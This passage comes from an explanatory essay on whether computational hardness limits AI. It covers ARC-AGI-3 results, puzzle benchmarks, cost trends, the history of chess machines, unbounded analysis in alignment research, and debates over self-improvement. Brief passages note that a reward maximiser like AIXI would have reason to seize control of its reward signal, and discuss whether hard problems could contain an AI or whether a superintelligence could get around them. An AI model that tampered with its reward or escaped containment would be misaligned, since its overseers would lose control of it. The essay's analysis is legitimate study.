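| None | 35.2%, about $49,800 | 96.7%, about $23,500 |

The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and compresses long histories. Without it, the model has to reconstruct anything it left out of its notes. On games Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter cut token use by 49 per cent. OpenAI had reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the same two features greatly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's results.

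Much early coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, the lower figure came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The organisers had expected systems to need many more actions than people, even after learning to finish the games. Astra kept compact notes, in its own notation, of where objects were and which actions to take next. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, it wrote a different set of tools for each game, including a program to search for a path through a maze, so once it understood a game, it could leave the search to an ordinary program.

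Astra still cost much more than human players. The semi-private set has 55 games, so the 99.9 per cent run cost about $342 per game. The organisers paid human players roughly $13 per game attempted and another $5 per game completed.

It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from a general ability to learn new games. The designers suspect that earlier models had in effect been trained for the previous two ARC tests. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the tests' colour numbering although its instructions never mentioned it. The designers deliberately made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, so training on the public games helps less. A developer could still train a model on many similar games, and ARC Prize doesn't say whether OpenAI did. If it did, some of the exploration took place before the test began.

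### Puzzles that still require search

Language models do worse on problems for which nobody knows a fast method. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) compares twelve models on matched pairs of problems, one NP-complete and the other in P, from families such as scheduling and edge colouring. Every model did better on the problems in P. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three strongest, solved 94.4 per cent of the problems in P and 68.4 per cent of the NP-complete ones.

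Complexity theory doesn't strictly predict this, because the instances have a fixed size. A plausible explanation is that a problem in P often has a short procedure that a model can learn once and follow, while an NP-complete problem may require the model to guess, reach a contradiction and backtrack.

The amount of computation this takes becomes clearer as puzzles get harder. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how GPT-5, released in 2025, did on 21 types of logic puzzle, with five puzzles at each difficulty level. The table shows how many it solved and the average number of tokens it wrote.

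| Puzzle | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 5 of 5, 2,319 | 5 of 5, 5,098 | 5 of 5, 13,840 | 0 of 5, 40,030 |
| Light Up | 5 of 5, 1,657 | 5 of 5, 7,587 | 5 of 5, 16,346 | 0 of 5, 29,066 |
| Dominosa | 5 of 5, 1,317 | 5 of 5, 10,460 | 5 of 5, 39,934 | 0 of 5, 21,611 |
| Galaxies | 5 of 5, 8,991 | 2 of 5, 21,186 | 0 of 5, 17,833 | 0 of 5, 5,402 |

In the first three puzzle types, each step in difficulty from trivial to normal multiplied the number of tokens by two to eight. Then the model failed completely. On hard Galaxies puzzles, it wrote less than on trivial ones. Five puzzles per level is a small sample, and newer models would probably get further before failing.

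*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that accuracy tends to collapse early on tasks with many interacting constraints, such as Sudoku, SAT and graph colouring. One wrong entry can spoil the whole solution, and the model may not detect it until much later. A model that can run code could often avoid this by passing the puzzle to a SAT solver.

As with travelling salesman tours, a puzzle's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. In *NOLLI* (2026), a collection of 15 types of puzzle in English and Korean, the harder puzzles were consistently larger in only eight types and were shorter in two others. A test that only makes the puzzles bigger can therefore miss much of what makes them hard.

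### Is the cost of a solved task falling?

How much learning saves depends on whether the task stays the same. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. But over the same period, the cost of running the newest models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

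Only part of the fall comes from better methods. Hardware also gets cheaper, and competition forces developers to cut prices. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms contribute about a factor of 3 per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses their data, gives a factor of 3.22 for a set of graduate-level science questions, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

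Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds a much slower decline. It estimates that the quality-adjusted price of a token fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 40 per cent, from January 2025 to July 2026, while a conventional index that follows the same models over time fell by only about 7 per cent. The estimate is sensitive to the measure of quality. Leaving out six doubtful reference points made the decline much slower under one method of calculation, but had a smaller effect under the method chosen in advance.

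The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the tokens used. If the price falls by 40 per cent while a model writes ten times as many tokens, the task costs six times as much. Zhu does not determine whether the price of completed work fell, since that would require monthly data on tokens per task. Gundlach and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the score and finding the cheapest model that reaches it, which is why they see a steeper fall.

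None of these figures cleanly separates the cost of training from the cost of use. Developers set their prices partly to recover what they spent on training, and they may sell at a loss. If a model cost $1 billion to train and handled 10 billion tasks, training would add 10 cents to each. That would be negligible for a $300 attempt at an Erdős problem, but it would be nearly the whole cost of a question that otherwise costs a tenth of a cent to answer.

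## When is finding a correct procedure harder than making it fast?

In the last section's examples, learning reduced the amount of search needed, but only on tasks that already had a test of success, such as the rules of chess or a checker for formal proofs. Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, think other tasks pose an earlier problem, because nobody can write down a correct procedure for them, even one that would take longer than the age of the universe to run. They usually illustrate this point with the history of chess machines.

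### From Poe to Deep Blue

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay in the Southern Literary Messenger about the Mechanical Turk, a figure in Turkish dress that sat at a large box and played chess against visitors. Poe concluded, correctly, that a person was inside the box. One of his arguments was that no pure machine could play chess.

In *The Works of Edgar Allan Poe, Volume 4*, Poe compares the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. Wheels and gears can carry out a calculation because each step necessarily follows from the one before. But "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other", and the opponent's free choices would upset any fixed sequence of movements. Poe thought this amounted to a mathematical proof that a mind controlled the Turk.

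He wrongly assumed that a machine has to know in advance what its opponent will do. It only needs a fixed reply to each possible move. In the subtraction game that starts from 8, the second player wins by answering 1 with 3, 2 with 2, and 3 with 1. The opponent can choose freely, but the replies are still as mechanical as addition. Given unlimited computing power, Shannon's 1950 program does the same for chess.

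Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, treats Shannon's program as an example of conceptual progress because it cleared up a confusion about what choosing a move involves. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 47 years after Shannon's paper, and getting there took further ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, that reduced the computation required. So a correct procedure that needs too much computation may be decades away from a practical one. But people who can't state any procedure don't yet understand the task, and faster computers won't change that. Researchers who make this argument think alignment is still where chess was in Poe's time, because nobody could write a program that would be a reliably benevolent AI even on an unlimited computer.

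### Did the confusion last until 1950?

Babbage had answered Poe long before Shannon, as he describes in his 1864 memoirs, republished by Standard Ebooks. He asked people of all ages and classes whether games of skill require human reason, and almost all said yes. A few who knew some mathematics accepted that a machine might play such games, but denied that anyone could build one, because even simple games have so many combinations.

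Babbage reasoned that after each reply the machine faces another position, so it only needs a way to find the best move in any position. It would check whether it could win immediately, then whether its opponent was about to win, then whether it could create two threats at once. If none of these checks decided the move, it would look three or more moves ahead. Babbage also dealt with a difficulty close to Poe's: if two moves were equally good, nothing would determine the choice, and the machine would try to make both. To break the tie, the machine would count the games it had won and make one move if the number was even and the other if it was odd.

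Babbage was much less successful in judging how much computation the procedure would take. He assumed 100 moves by each side and decided that his planned Analytical Engine could represent far more combinations than chess required. By Shannon's estimate of 1,000 continuations for each pair of moves, games of that length have 10³⁰⁰ lines of play. Babbage may have been counting the possible contents of the engine's memory. A store of 1,000 numbers with 40 digits each has 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so in that sense he was right. But the engine would still have had to work through the lines one after another.

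In July 1864, The Spectator reported Babbage's claim that automatons could play all games of skill "in principle at least". Poe had also underestimated how much computation this would take. In the Southern Literary Messenger, he argued that the Turk couldn't be a machine because it sometimes lost. He thought that once an inventor had found the principle that let a machine win one game, extending it to win every game would be no harder. Exhaustive search plays perfectly, though perfect play may only draw, but the programs that were practical to run kept losing for decades.

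### What Zermelo proved

In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo asked whether the value of a chess position can be defined objectively, without mentioning a "perfect player". He said he was not offering a method of practical play and called the number of continuations a "practically insurmountable obstacle". Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translate his paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and show that his aim was different from proving the result textbooks often credit to him: either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw.

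Zermelo defined a forced win using sets of continuations. White can force a win within r moves if some set of continuations includes an answer to everything Black might do, and every continuation in the set ends in a White win within r moves. He also claimed that a player who can force a win never needs more moves than there are positions in the game. He had no fifty-move rule, so games could go on forever, and an exhaustive search needs a limit like this one. A program could list every line of play up to the limit and look for a suitable set, but Zermelo didn't give one. Schwalbe and Walker add that he didn't work backwards from the end of the game either, although many authors say he did.

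Zermelo's proof of the limit had a gap. He argued that if a position occurs twice, White could win sooner by playing the first time as he would the second time. The Hungarian mathematician Dénes König pointed out that Black might then reply differently. *Introduction to Zermerlo’s 1913 and 1927b* (Larson, 2008) explains how Zermelo repaired the proof.

The repair works much like the limit on passes in the marking procedure for n × n chess. If White needs ten moves to win against the best defence, some reply by Black leaves White needing nine, then eight, and so on down to one. These positions are all different, so White never needs more moves to win than there are positions.

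Larson says that the three-way result follows from Zermelo's claims, but that Zermelo's arguments for it are incomplete. László Kalmár proved it in a 1928–29 paper. MacQuarrie, in *Mathematics and Chess*, also denies that Zermelo proved it, and notes that chess is in theory no less determinable than noughts and crosses. Larson found nobody except König and Kalmár who cited Zermelo's paper before 1953, so it probably had little influence on the first chess programs.

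### The part played by Church and Turing

Alignment researchers suggest that Shannon found the procedure more easily than Poe could have because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had meanwhile explained what computation is. In 1936 both gave exact definitions of what a step-by-step procedure can calculate, and Turing described a single machine that can imitate every other. After that, mathematicians could prove or refute the claim that no machine could ever do a given task. Turing proved, for example, that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

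Babbage answered the chess question without this theory, so it can't have been necessary. But he had already designed a general-purpose computing machine, and he reached his answer by thinking about what that machine could do. This fits a weaker version of the explanation, that a general idea of mechanism helps people see how a machine could perform a particular task. Turing also worked on chess directly. In 1948, he and David Champernowne wrote a chess program on paper that looked a short way ahead.

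Babbage's answer appeared 28 years after Poe's essay, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov 133 years after that. In chess, then, making a correct procedure fast enough took much longer than finding one. The history does support the claim that these are separate achievements, since Babbage found a procedure while badly misjudging how hard it would be to make it fast.

### How unbounded analysis works

Unbounded analysis is the study of how a program would behave with more computing power than any physical machine could supply. Alignment researchers use it on tasks for which nobody has a correct procedure. The basic test is whether they could write the program if they had an unlimited computer.

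Suppose a philosopher says that an ideal chess program picks the move m with the greatest goodness, G(m). A programmer can write the code that displays the board, reads the opponent's moves and compares the values of G. The programmer can use random numbers as placeholders for those values, but nobody can supply the real ones because the philosopher never said what G depends on. In Shannon's program, by contrast, every label comes from the rules of chess. People can often spot a missing definition like G's on a whiteboard, without writing any working code.

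A finite machine could in principle finish Shannon's search, but no computer can run AIXI, even with unlimited time. Researchers sometimes allow uncomputable definitions anyway. AIXI is important to them because it defines an agent completely, so they can work out exactly what it would try to do. For example, it maximises a reward signal, so it would have reason to seize control of that signal if it could.

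The method has had less success with agents that change their own code. Researchers want to describe an agent that would choose to build a successor like itself, with the same goals. They require the agent to approve its successor by reasoning about it in general terms, without predicting its every action. They rule out exact simulation because an agent has to be larger than anything it simulates exactly, so each generation would be smaller than the last.

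They then tried agents that search for logical proofs that a successor will behave well, much as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. This approach has a problem that unlimited computing power doesn't solve. A consistent logical system of this kind can't prove that everything it proves is true, so an agent that demands such a proof can approve only successors that reason with a weaker system than its own. The problem would have been hard to find by building a program, since no AI program of the time could reason about its own code in this way.

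Another problem concerns agents that are part of the world they act on. AIXI does its calculations outside its environment, but a real agent's computer is a physical object, so the agent could drop an anvil on it. A lazy solution is to calculate the reward as before and add a term for "the value of all effects on the agent's own hardware". Nobody knows how to calculate that term, so the formula looks complete but leaves the whole problem unsolved, as the philosopher's G did.

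The method's own advocates admit that exact simulation assumes away the hard part of self-modification, and that the extra term hides the hard part of being embedded in the world. They suggest treating a paper that was very easy to write as a warning sign. They also admit that some mistakes go unnoticed because nobody can run the programs, and that the results may not carry over to real programs. The lack of testing is a serious weakness. A chess programmer learns from lost games that an idea is bad, but someone doing unbounded analysis mostly has to judge whether a solution still contains the original difficulty. The work on self-modifying agents went on for about nine years purely on paper.

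### What perfect play leaves out

One objection is that exhaustive search doesn't fully describe good play, even in chess. It finds the result a player can guarantee against every possible opponent, but people play against particular opponents, and neither side can foresee every line of play.

Suppose a strong opponent leaves a queen where White can apparently take it for nothing. Such a player might do this by accident in 1 game in 1,000, and as a trap too deep for White to see in 3. The queen is then a trap three times out of four, so White should be suspicious. If a beginner does it by accident in 100 games in 1,000 and as a trap in 1, it is almost certainly a mistake. The position and its value under perfect play are the same in both cases.

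A strange sacrifice is weaker evidence of a trap when the opponent is already losing, because a losing player has little to lose by gambling. Similarly, a dealer who receives an order to buy a share should suspect that the buyer knows something the dealer doesn't, and set the price accordingly.

Shannon's exhaustive program would also have no basis for preferring a move that is difficult to answer in a lost position, because it would label every move a loss. LeelaPieceOdds, a chess program designed to beat people after starting the game a piece or more down, would almost certainly lose to a perfect opponent. It wins by setting problems that people fail to solve.

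Defenders reply that this is a different task. A player who could see the whole game would never need to guess whether a queen was bait. The critic has partly accepted this and now says only that exhaustive search omits things a limited player needs to know. Another reply is that the new task has an unbounded solution too. Let p stand for each program that might be choosing the opponent's moves. The value of a position is then

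V = Σ P(p | moves so far) · E(p),

where P is the probability that the opponent is p, and E(p) is the average score the player can expect against p, with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw. Suppose a quiet move leads to a draw against everyone, while a tricky move beats 40 per cent of likely opponents and draws with the rest. The quiet move is worth 0.5 and the tricky one 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Exhaustive search labels both as draws.

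The formula resolves the complaint about lost positions if someone supplies the initial probabilities. It doesn't help with the suspicious queen, because a player who can calculate V already sees every trap. To study that problem, researchers have to assume a limited player. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a suitable standard, the best program that a given machine can run. With unlimited computing, one could find it by testing every program that fits on the machine. This method passes the test of unbounded analysis and can define good play by a limited player, but the critic is right that it doesn't explain how the winning program copes with its limits.

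### Systems that learned what nobody could specify

A broader objection is that, with learned systems, a team can apparently get a fast procedure without understanding the task. Nobody has written down a definition of a cat that would let even a computer with unlimited power pick out photographs of cats, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. Language models have since learned to translate and summarise, which nobody could specify either.

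Defenders can answer that the developers had specified a task: matching the labels that people had given to about 1.2 million photographs. With unlimited computing power, they could have gone through all programs from the shortest up and kept the first one that fit the labels, in the spirit of Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Training a network is a substitute that takes far less computation. This reply is fair, but it concedes a lot. The specification was only a set of examples, and the people who labeled them couldn't have said what rule they were following, so the developers succeeded despite the kind of confusion Poe had.

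Examples are less reliable as a test when a program searches hard for something that scores well. In 2014 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that a trained network would label with high confidence. They found patterns that looked to people like static or abstract designs, but that the network classified as familiar objects with more than 99 per cent confidence. The network did well on ordinary photographs, but almost all possible images look nothing like photographs, and nobody had labelled those. A more thorough search would find more such errors, so extra computing makes an imperfect test less trustworthy.

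Someone who raised the learning objection conceded that while training may be enough for a well-specified problem like chess, a benevolent AI might still require a proper theory.

### Fast answers, and questions without a test

Much of the disagreement disappears once we know whether a task has an agreed test of success. If it does, and there are finitely many candidates, exhaustive search is a correct procedure and the only difficulty is making it fast.

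Factoring a large number into primes is a problem where a correct method is easy to find but a fast one is hard. It is clear what counts as a factor, and anyone can check an answer with one multiplication. A schoolchild can describe a correct method, which is to try dividing by 2, 3, 4 and so on. In 2020 a team led by Fabrice Boudot factored a 250-digit number whose two prime factors have 125 digits each. The schoolchild's method would need more than 10¹²⁴ divisions, which would take over 10¹⁰⁷ years at a billion per second. Boudot's team needed about 2,700 years of processor time, spread over many machines, using a much faster method that took mathematicians great ingenuity to find.

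Now suppose a hospital has one liver to transplant and wants a program that allocates it fairly.

| Patient | Years on the waiting list | Extra years of life expected | Time left without a transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 20 | 2 years |
| Ben | 5 | 12 | 1 year |
| Cara | ½ | 6 | 1 week |

Ana should get the liver if fairness means saving the most years of life, Ben if it means respecting the queue, and Cara if it means helping the most urgent case. There are only three options, so comparing them takes little time. A computer with unlimited power could make the forecasts more accurate, but it couldn't choose between the three rules. It could perhaps simulate a thousand years of public debate, but someone would still have to decide who took part and how the debate ended.

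Once the hospital has chosen a rule, a computer can apply it quickly even to a large case. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to give a hundred livers to a hundred patients. If the rule scores each pairing and the aim is the highest total, a standard matching algorithm finds the best allocation in roughly a million steps. The difficulty is that the hospital has no test for whether an allocation is right, unlike in factoring, where an answer is easy to check but takes a very long search to find.

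Many tasks lie between these two. People can recognise a cat without being able to define one, so their judgement provides a test that a network can learn from. The hospital could likewise train a program on doctors' past decisions. The program would do well where the doctors agreed, but where they disagreed it would reproduce the more common view in the records, and training could not show that this view was fair.

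A precise definition of success isn't always enough to find a correct procedure. The definition of a program stopping is clear, but Turing proved that no general method can decide whether any given program will stop. There is no limit to the number of steps to check, so an exhaustive search may never end. Chess doesn't have this problem because it has a finite number of positions.

### Is the search for a general solver itself too hard?

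In the mid-2010s, before large language models, an alignment researcher applied these ideas to the design of a general intelligence. If a program's intelligence can be measured numerically, designing an AI means searching for a program with a high score. Exhaustive search would find the best program of any given length, but the researcher conjectured that the difficulty of this search grows exponentially with the program's length. If so, an intelligent program would be hard to find even if it ran quickly.

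The support for the conjecture is mostly analogy. Like a fast program for an NP-complete problem, a general intelligence would be a single tool for a huge range of problems, and such tools tend not to exist. Solomonoff's method of prediction also becomes exponentially slow when run on a computer, taking about T·2ᵀ steps to consider programs that run for up to T steps.

Evolution nevertheless produced people, which on this argument was luck. This explanation depends entirely on the selection effect that Guerzhoy mentions. In an infinite universe, even a search that is extremely unlikely to succeed will succeed somewhere. The author concluded that engineers would probably be unable to design a general intelligence from scratch and would have to copy one from the brain.

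The author also considered the timing of the lucky step. If it could have come at any time while Earth was habitable, it would be suspicious to find it immediately after some ordinary preparation for intelligence, such as the evolution of hands. The author estimates that hands appeared about 100 million years ago and that Earth will lose its trees in about 600 million years. On that scale, a gap of 100 million years isn't short enough to count against luck, but it doesn't count much in favour of it either.

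Critics replied that nobody needs the most intelligent program of a given length. Good approximate solutions are easy to find for many NP-hard problems, so proving that the best program is hard to find would be little evidence that one as capable as a person is hard to find. The search might also be feasible at the size required, even if its difficulty grows exponentially. The author largely accepted both points, but still thought a proof would make it seem less likely that such a program could be designed.

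The argument also relies on a measure that adds a program's length in bits to the logarithm of its running time. A critic pointed out that search time barely affects this measure. A computer that does a billion steps per second for 2¹⁰⁰ years takes about 2¹⁵⁵ steps, which adds only 155 to the total, while a few kilobytes of program add tens of thousands. A high score can therefore come entirely from length, and length alone doesn't make something hard to find. A million coin tosses almost certainly produce a string with no short description, but producing it takes no skill. The difficulty of finding a program depends on how many programs would be good enough and how well progress can be measured during the search.

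Other replies drew on biology. Dolphins, octopuses and some birds are fairly intelligent, although their lineages separated from ours long ago. If several lineages reached that level independently, it can't have required extraordinary luck. The lucky step could still have come later, between apes and people. Another commenter noted that every human embryo reliably builds a brain from a few tens of thousands of genes, so engineers could study a process that happens all the time. That makes copying, which the author had already recommended, more promising, but it doesn't show how hard the process was to discover.

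Later AI systems are better evidence. The author cited theorem proving as a creative task at which the AI of the time failed. Language models have since proved open mathematical conjectures, and developers found those models by training networks step by step, without copying a brain. Finding a capable program was evidently much easier than the conjecture suggested.

A defender of the argument could still reply that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which evolved minds produced, and may have obtained the hard part of the design from it instead of finding it afresh. AlphaZero learned without any human games, but only in games whose rules supplied a perfect test of success. Training a general system without any human text or examples would be a better test, but nobody has yet produced such a system with abilities comparable to those of language models.

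## Does hardness limit what a more capable machine could achieve?

Suppose engineers do find a very capable general program. Some writers argue that it still couldn't achieve much more than people do, because the problems that matter are hard for any solver. At its strongest, the argument has four steps:

1. Most important problems are hard, meaning that the work they take grows steeply with their size.
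2. A more capable machine can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than people can.
3. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards.
4. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run, even if many such machines exist.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI and statistics, sets out the argument that computational hardness limits what a more capable machine could achieve, then disputes its premises. One is that most important problems are hard in the sense the theorems describe. The theorems concern exact answers to the worst cases, while SAT solvers and route planners succeed on typical cases or with answers close to the best. Some important problems may still be that hard, and for those, more computing power only slightly increases the size of the problems a machine can solve.

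### Naam's shrinking successor

Ramez Naam applied the argument to machines that design better machines. He wrote that if the difficulty of designing intelligence grows with the square of the level reached, a machine twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

This figure follows if a machine of level L takes L² units of work to design and a designer of level C does C units per period. In one period, a machine of level 2 does 2 units, enough to design a machine of level √2, or about 1.41, which is 70 per cent of its own level. But the machine of level 2 took 4 units to design, so its makers, at level 1, must have worked for four periods. Given four periods, it would do 8 units and could design a machine of level √8, or about 2.83. Branwen points out that the machine could also copy itself, so its successor would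 never have to be weaker.

In a second post, Naam assumed that a designer of level 1 can build a machine of level 2, and reported a reader's calculations for later generations. Under the square rule, if every generation has the same resources, each level is twice the square root of the one before, so the levels rise towards 4 but never pass it. Naam concluded that almost any difficulty that grows faster than the level rules out a runaway. The result changes completely if the resources double with each generation.

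| Generation | Level with fixed resources | Level if resources double each time |
|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 |
| First machine | 2 | 2 |
| Second machine | 2.83 | 4 |
| Third machine | 3.36 | 8 |
| Fourth machine | 3.67 | 16 |

Naam acknowledged that the calculations left out new hardware. He also thought the difficulty might grow exponentially. If each extra unit of intelligence doubled the work, doubling the resources would eventually add little more than one unit per generation. Nobody has evidence for either rule, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence.

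Branwen also objects that growth can matter even if it eventually stops. Even with fixed resources, Naam's second model ends with a machine at four times the level of the team that started the process.

### Fishing for ideas

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, reaches a similar conclusion without using complexity theory. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same decline because it comes from the problems rather than the researchers.

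He also warns of bottlenecks. If a machine can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

Thorstad argues against the idea that self-improving machines will soon become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows that much in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad notes that a famous model from 1960 projected an infinite human population by 2026.

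These are good reasons to doubt an explosion on Bostrom's schedule, but they don't show that progress will be slow. Thorstad's own examples include Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, yet the doubling continued because companies spent far more on research. Self-improving AI could overcome diminishing returns in the same way if better machines supplied enough additional research.

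### Better heuristics than ours

Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, drew a more comforting conclusion from complexity theory. He argued that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who work at that boundary need never run out of work. He thought that intelligence also covers tasks of widely differing complexity, and that many of them would remain beyond automation.

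But a problem that is hard for every computer is also hard for people. Branwen notes that chess and Go, Myhrvold's own examples of success in AI, are hard in this sense, and machines now beat every human player at both.

In a passage that Branwen quotes, Scott Aaronson argues that if P ≠ NP, the limit plausibly applies to human brains as much as to electronic computers. To overtake people, machines would only need heuristics less imperfect than the ones we got from evolution, not fast solutions to every problem in NP.

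Better heuristics can let a machine solve much larger instances of a problem without making the problem tractable. In 10¹² steps, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps can solve instances up to size 39, and one that takes 1.1ⁿ steps can solve instances up to size 289. Both methods take exponential time, so a theorem that rules out polynomial-time methods is compatible with either.

Branwen also replies that machines can run faster and use more computers. Careful programming and specialised chips can speed up a calculation by several orders of magnitude. Large technology companies already control millions of processor cores, and nobody has come close to the limit of what could be built. He thinks such gains could increase the size of solvable problems twofold, tenfold or more.

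Faster machines and more of them could solve much larger problems if the work grows like n³, where n is the problem size, but not if it grows like 2ⁿ, when going from size 40 to size 80 takes about a trillion times as much computing. Whether a better machine could solve only slightly larger problems therefore depends on how steeply the work grows for the best method available.

### When a small advantage is worth a lot

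Branwen is more convincing when he argues that small improvements can bring large rewards. In a competition, the winner may take most of the prize even when the margin is small, as when a horse wins a race by a fraction of a second. Shipping companies have profit margins of only a few per cent, so one that removed the last 1 or 2 per cent of waste from its routes would have a major advantage over its rivals.

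Repetition also magnifies a small advantage. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2,882 with the 3,358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. If the two ratings were on the same scale, Komodo would score about 94 per cent of the points against Carlsen. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Similarly, raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent raises its chance of completing a 100-step plan from 37 to 90 per cent.

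His broadest example is the brain, which has 71 million neurons in a house mouse, 760 million in a cat and 86 billion in a person. Ability seems to grow much more slowly than the number of neurons, yet the extra neurons let people take control of the planet.

These examples refute the claim as a general rule, but it still holds for many problems. The best tour found so far of the world's cities is already within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible, so a perfect solver could barely shorten it. Branwen's reply about the long run is weaker, because although advantages can compound, as he says, rivals can copy a successful method and catch up.

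He adds that machines could transform society without being better than people at any single task, because anyone with enough hardware could copy them. A world champion at Go is selected from millions of children and trained for more than 15 years, but AlphaZero can be copied onto another computer. Naam replies in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that more agents solve many problems sooner but help much less with harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems often diminish very quickly and may stop altogether. This would limit what the copies could discover, but a million copies of a competent engineer could still do a great deal of ordinary work.

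Branwen says that any one of his objections would destroy the argument. A single false premise does make an argument unsound, but its conclusion may still be true. He has shown that complexity theory can't establish that AI's consequences will be small, but he hasn't shown that they will be large.

### Can hard problems keep a machine contained?

Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, finds hardness reassuring. In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, he argues that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence or calculate its limits, because the word has no precise meaning. Complexity theorists can prove theorems about problems, and those theorems hold however clever the solver is. He suggests using hard problems as barriers around AI systems, the way cryptographers use them to protect messages. Even if nobody does this, he expects naturally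 occurring hard problems to limit AI, just as they limit us.

*10 quick takes about AGI* takes the opposite view, that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI. One commenter on the post accepted that even a superintelligence might be unable to break some ciphers, but doubted that this would protect anyone, because a machine that could take a person's computer apart atom by atom wouldn't need the key to their bitcoin wallet. The commenter also pointed out that people have designed engines and processors, although trying designs at random would never have produced either.

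Adams is probably right about ciphers, because cryptographers choose problems whose typical instances seem to be hard. An unbreakable cipher would be a practical limit, so the claim that complexity theory has no practical implications is too strong. But we rarely have similar reason to think that typical instances of natural problems are hard, and hardness didn't stop people from building computers and AI. Every solver has limits, but we can't infer from this how far beyond human ability those limits lie.

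Adams also wants people who call for extreme measures against AI to argue as rigorously as complexity theorists do. But if nobody can prove theorems about intelligence because it lacks a definition, nobody can prove whether an intelligent machine will be harmful or harmless.

### Open questions in mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of these arguments because there are theorems about how difficult it is, and machines have recently produced results in it. The philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* that settling open questions will remain difficult for computers for essentially the same reason it is difficult for people.

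They treat every open question as a case of deciding whether a statement follows from a fixed set of axioms. No algorithm can do this for every statement if the axioms are strong enough to cover modern mathematics, just as none can determine for every program whether it will stop.

Dean and Naibo then considered three successes of automated methods. A theorem prover had settled a question about Boolean algebras, a SAT solver had settled one about Pythagorean triples, and a language model combined with other tools had improved a bound in combinatorics. They argued that all three methods were forms of brute force because they generated and tested candidates. They also argued that the results had low logical complexity, meaning that each amounts to a claim that some finite object passes a mechanical check, which a search can prove by finding the object.

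Results from 2026 have made this description out of date. Dean and Naibo's examples of open questions include the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI has since reported an AI-generated proof that settles it, according to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). The AI-produced proofs of VP ≠ VNP followed in November. VP ≠ VNP means that, for every fixed power of n, some calculation in a certain family needs more operations than that power allows, so no single finite example could prove it. If the proofs are correct, machines can now settle statements of higher logical complexity than those in Dean and Naibo's examples.

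Dean and Naibo could still call the method brute force, since a system that writes and checks proofs is also generating and testing. But the label would then no longer imply that the method is confined to simple statements, because every provable statement, however complex, has a proof that a program can check.

Their general point still holds. No machine will ever settle every question, and most of Epoch AI's Erdős problems were still open in late October. But the theorem gives no reason to expect any particular question to be solvable by people and not by machines. Myhrvold was probably right that mathematics will never run out of hard problems, but people may not be the ones who solve them.

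### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Whether better machines can overcome diminishing returns in AI research is partly a question of measurement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. In their model, this happens if

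r · e · s > 1.

- r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers can train an equally capable model with less computing. Both quantities have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.
- e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
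- s is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.72. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at 6.5.

So e has to exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point must make research about 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point added about 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself but is getting stronger.

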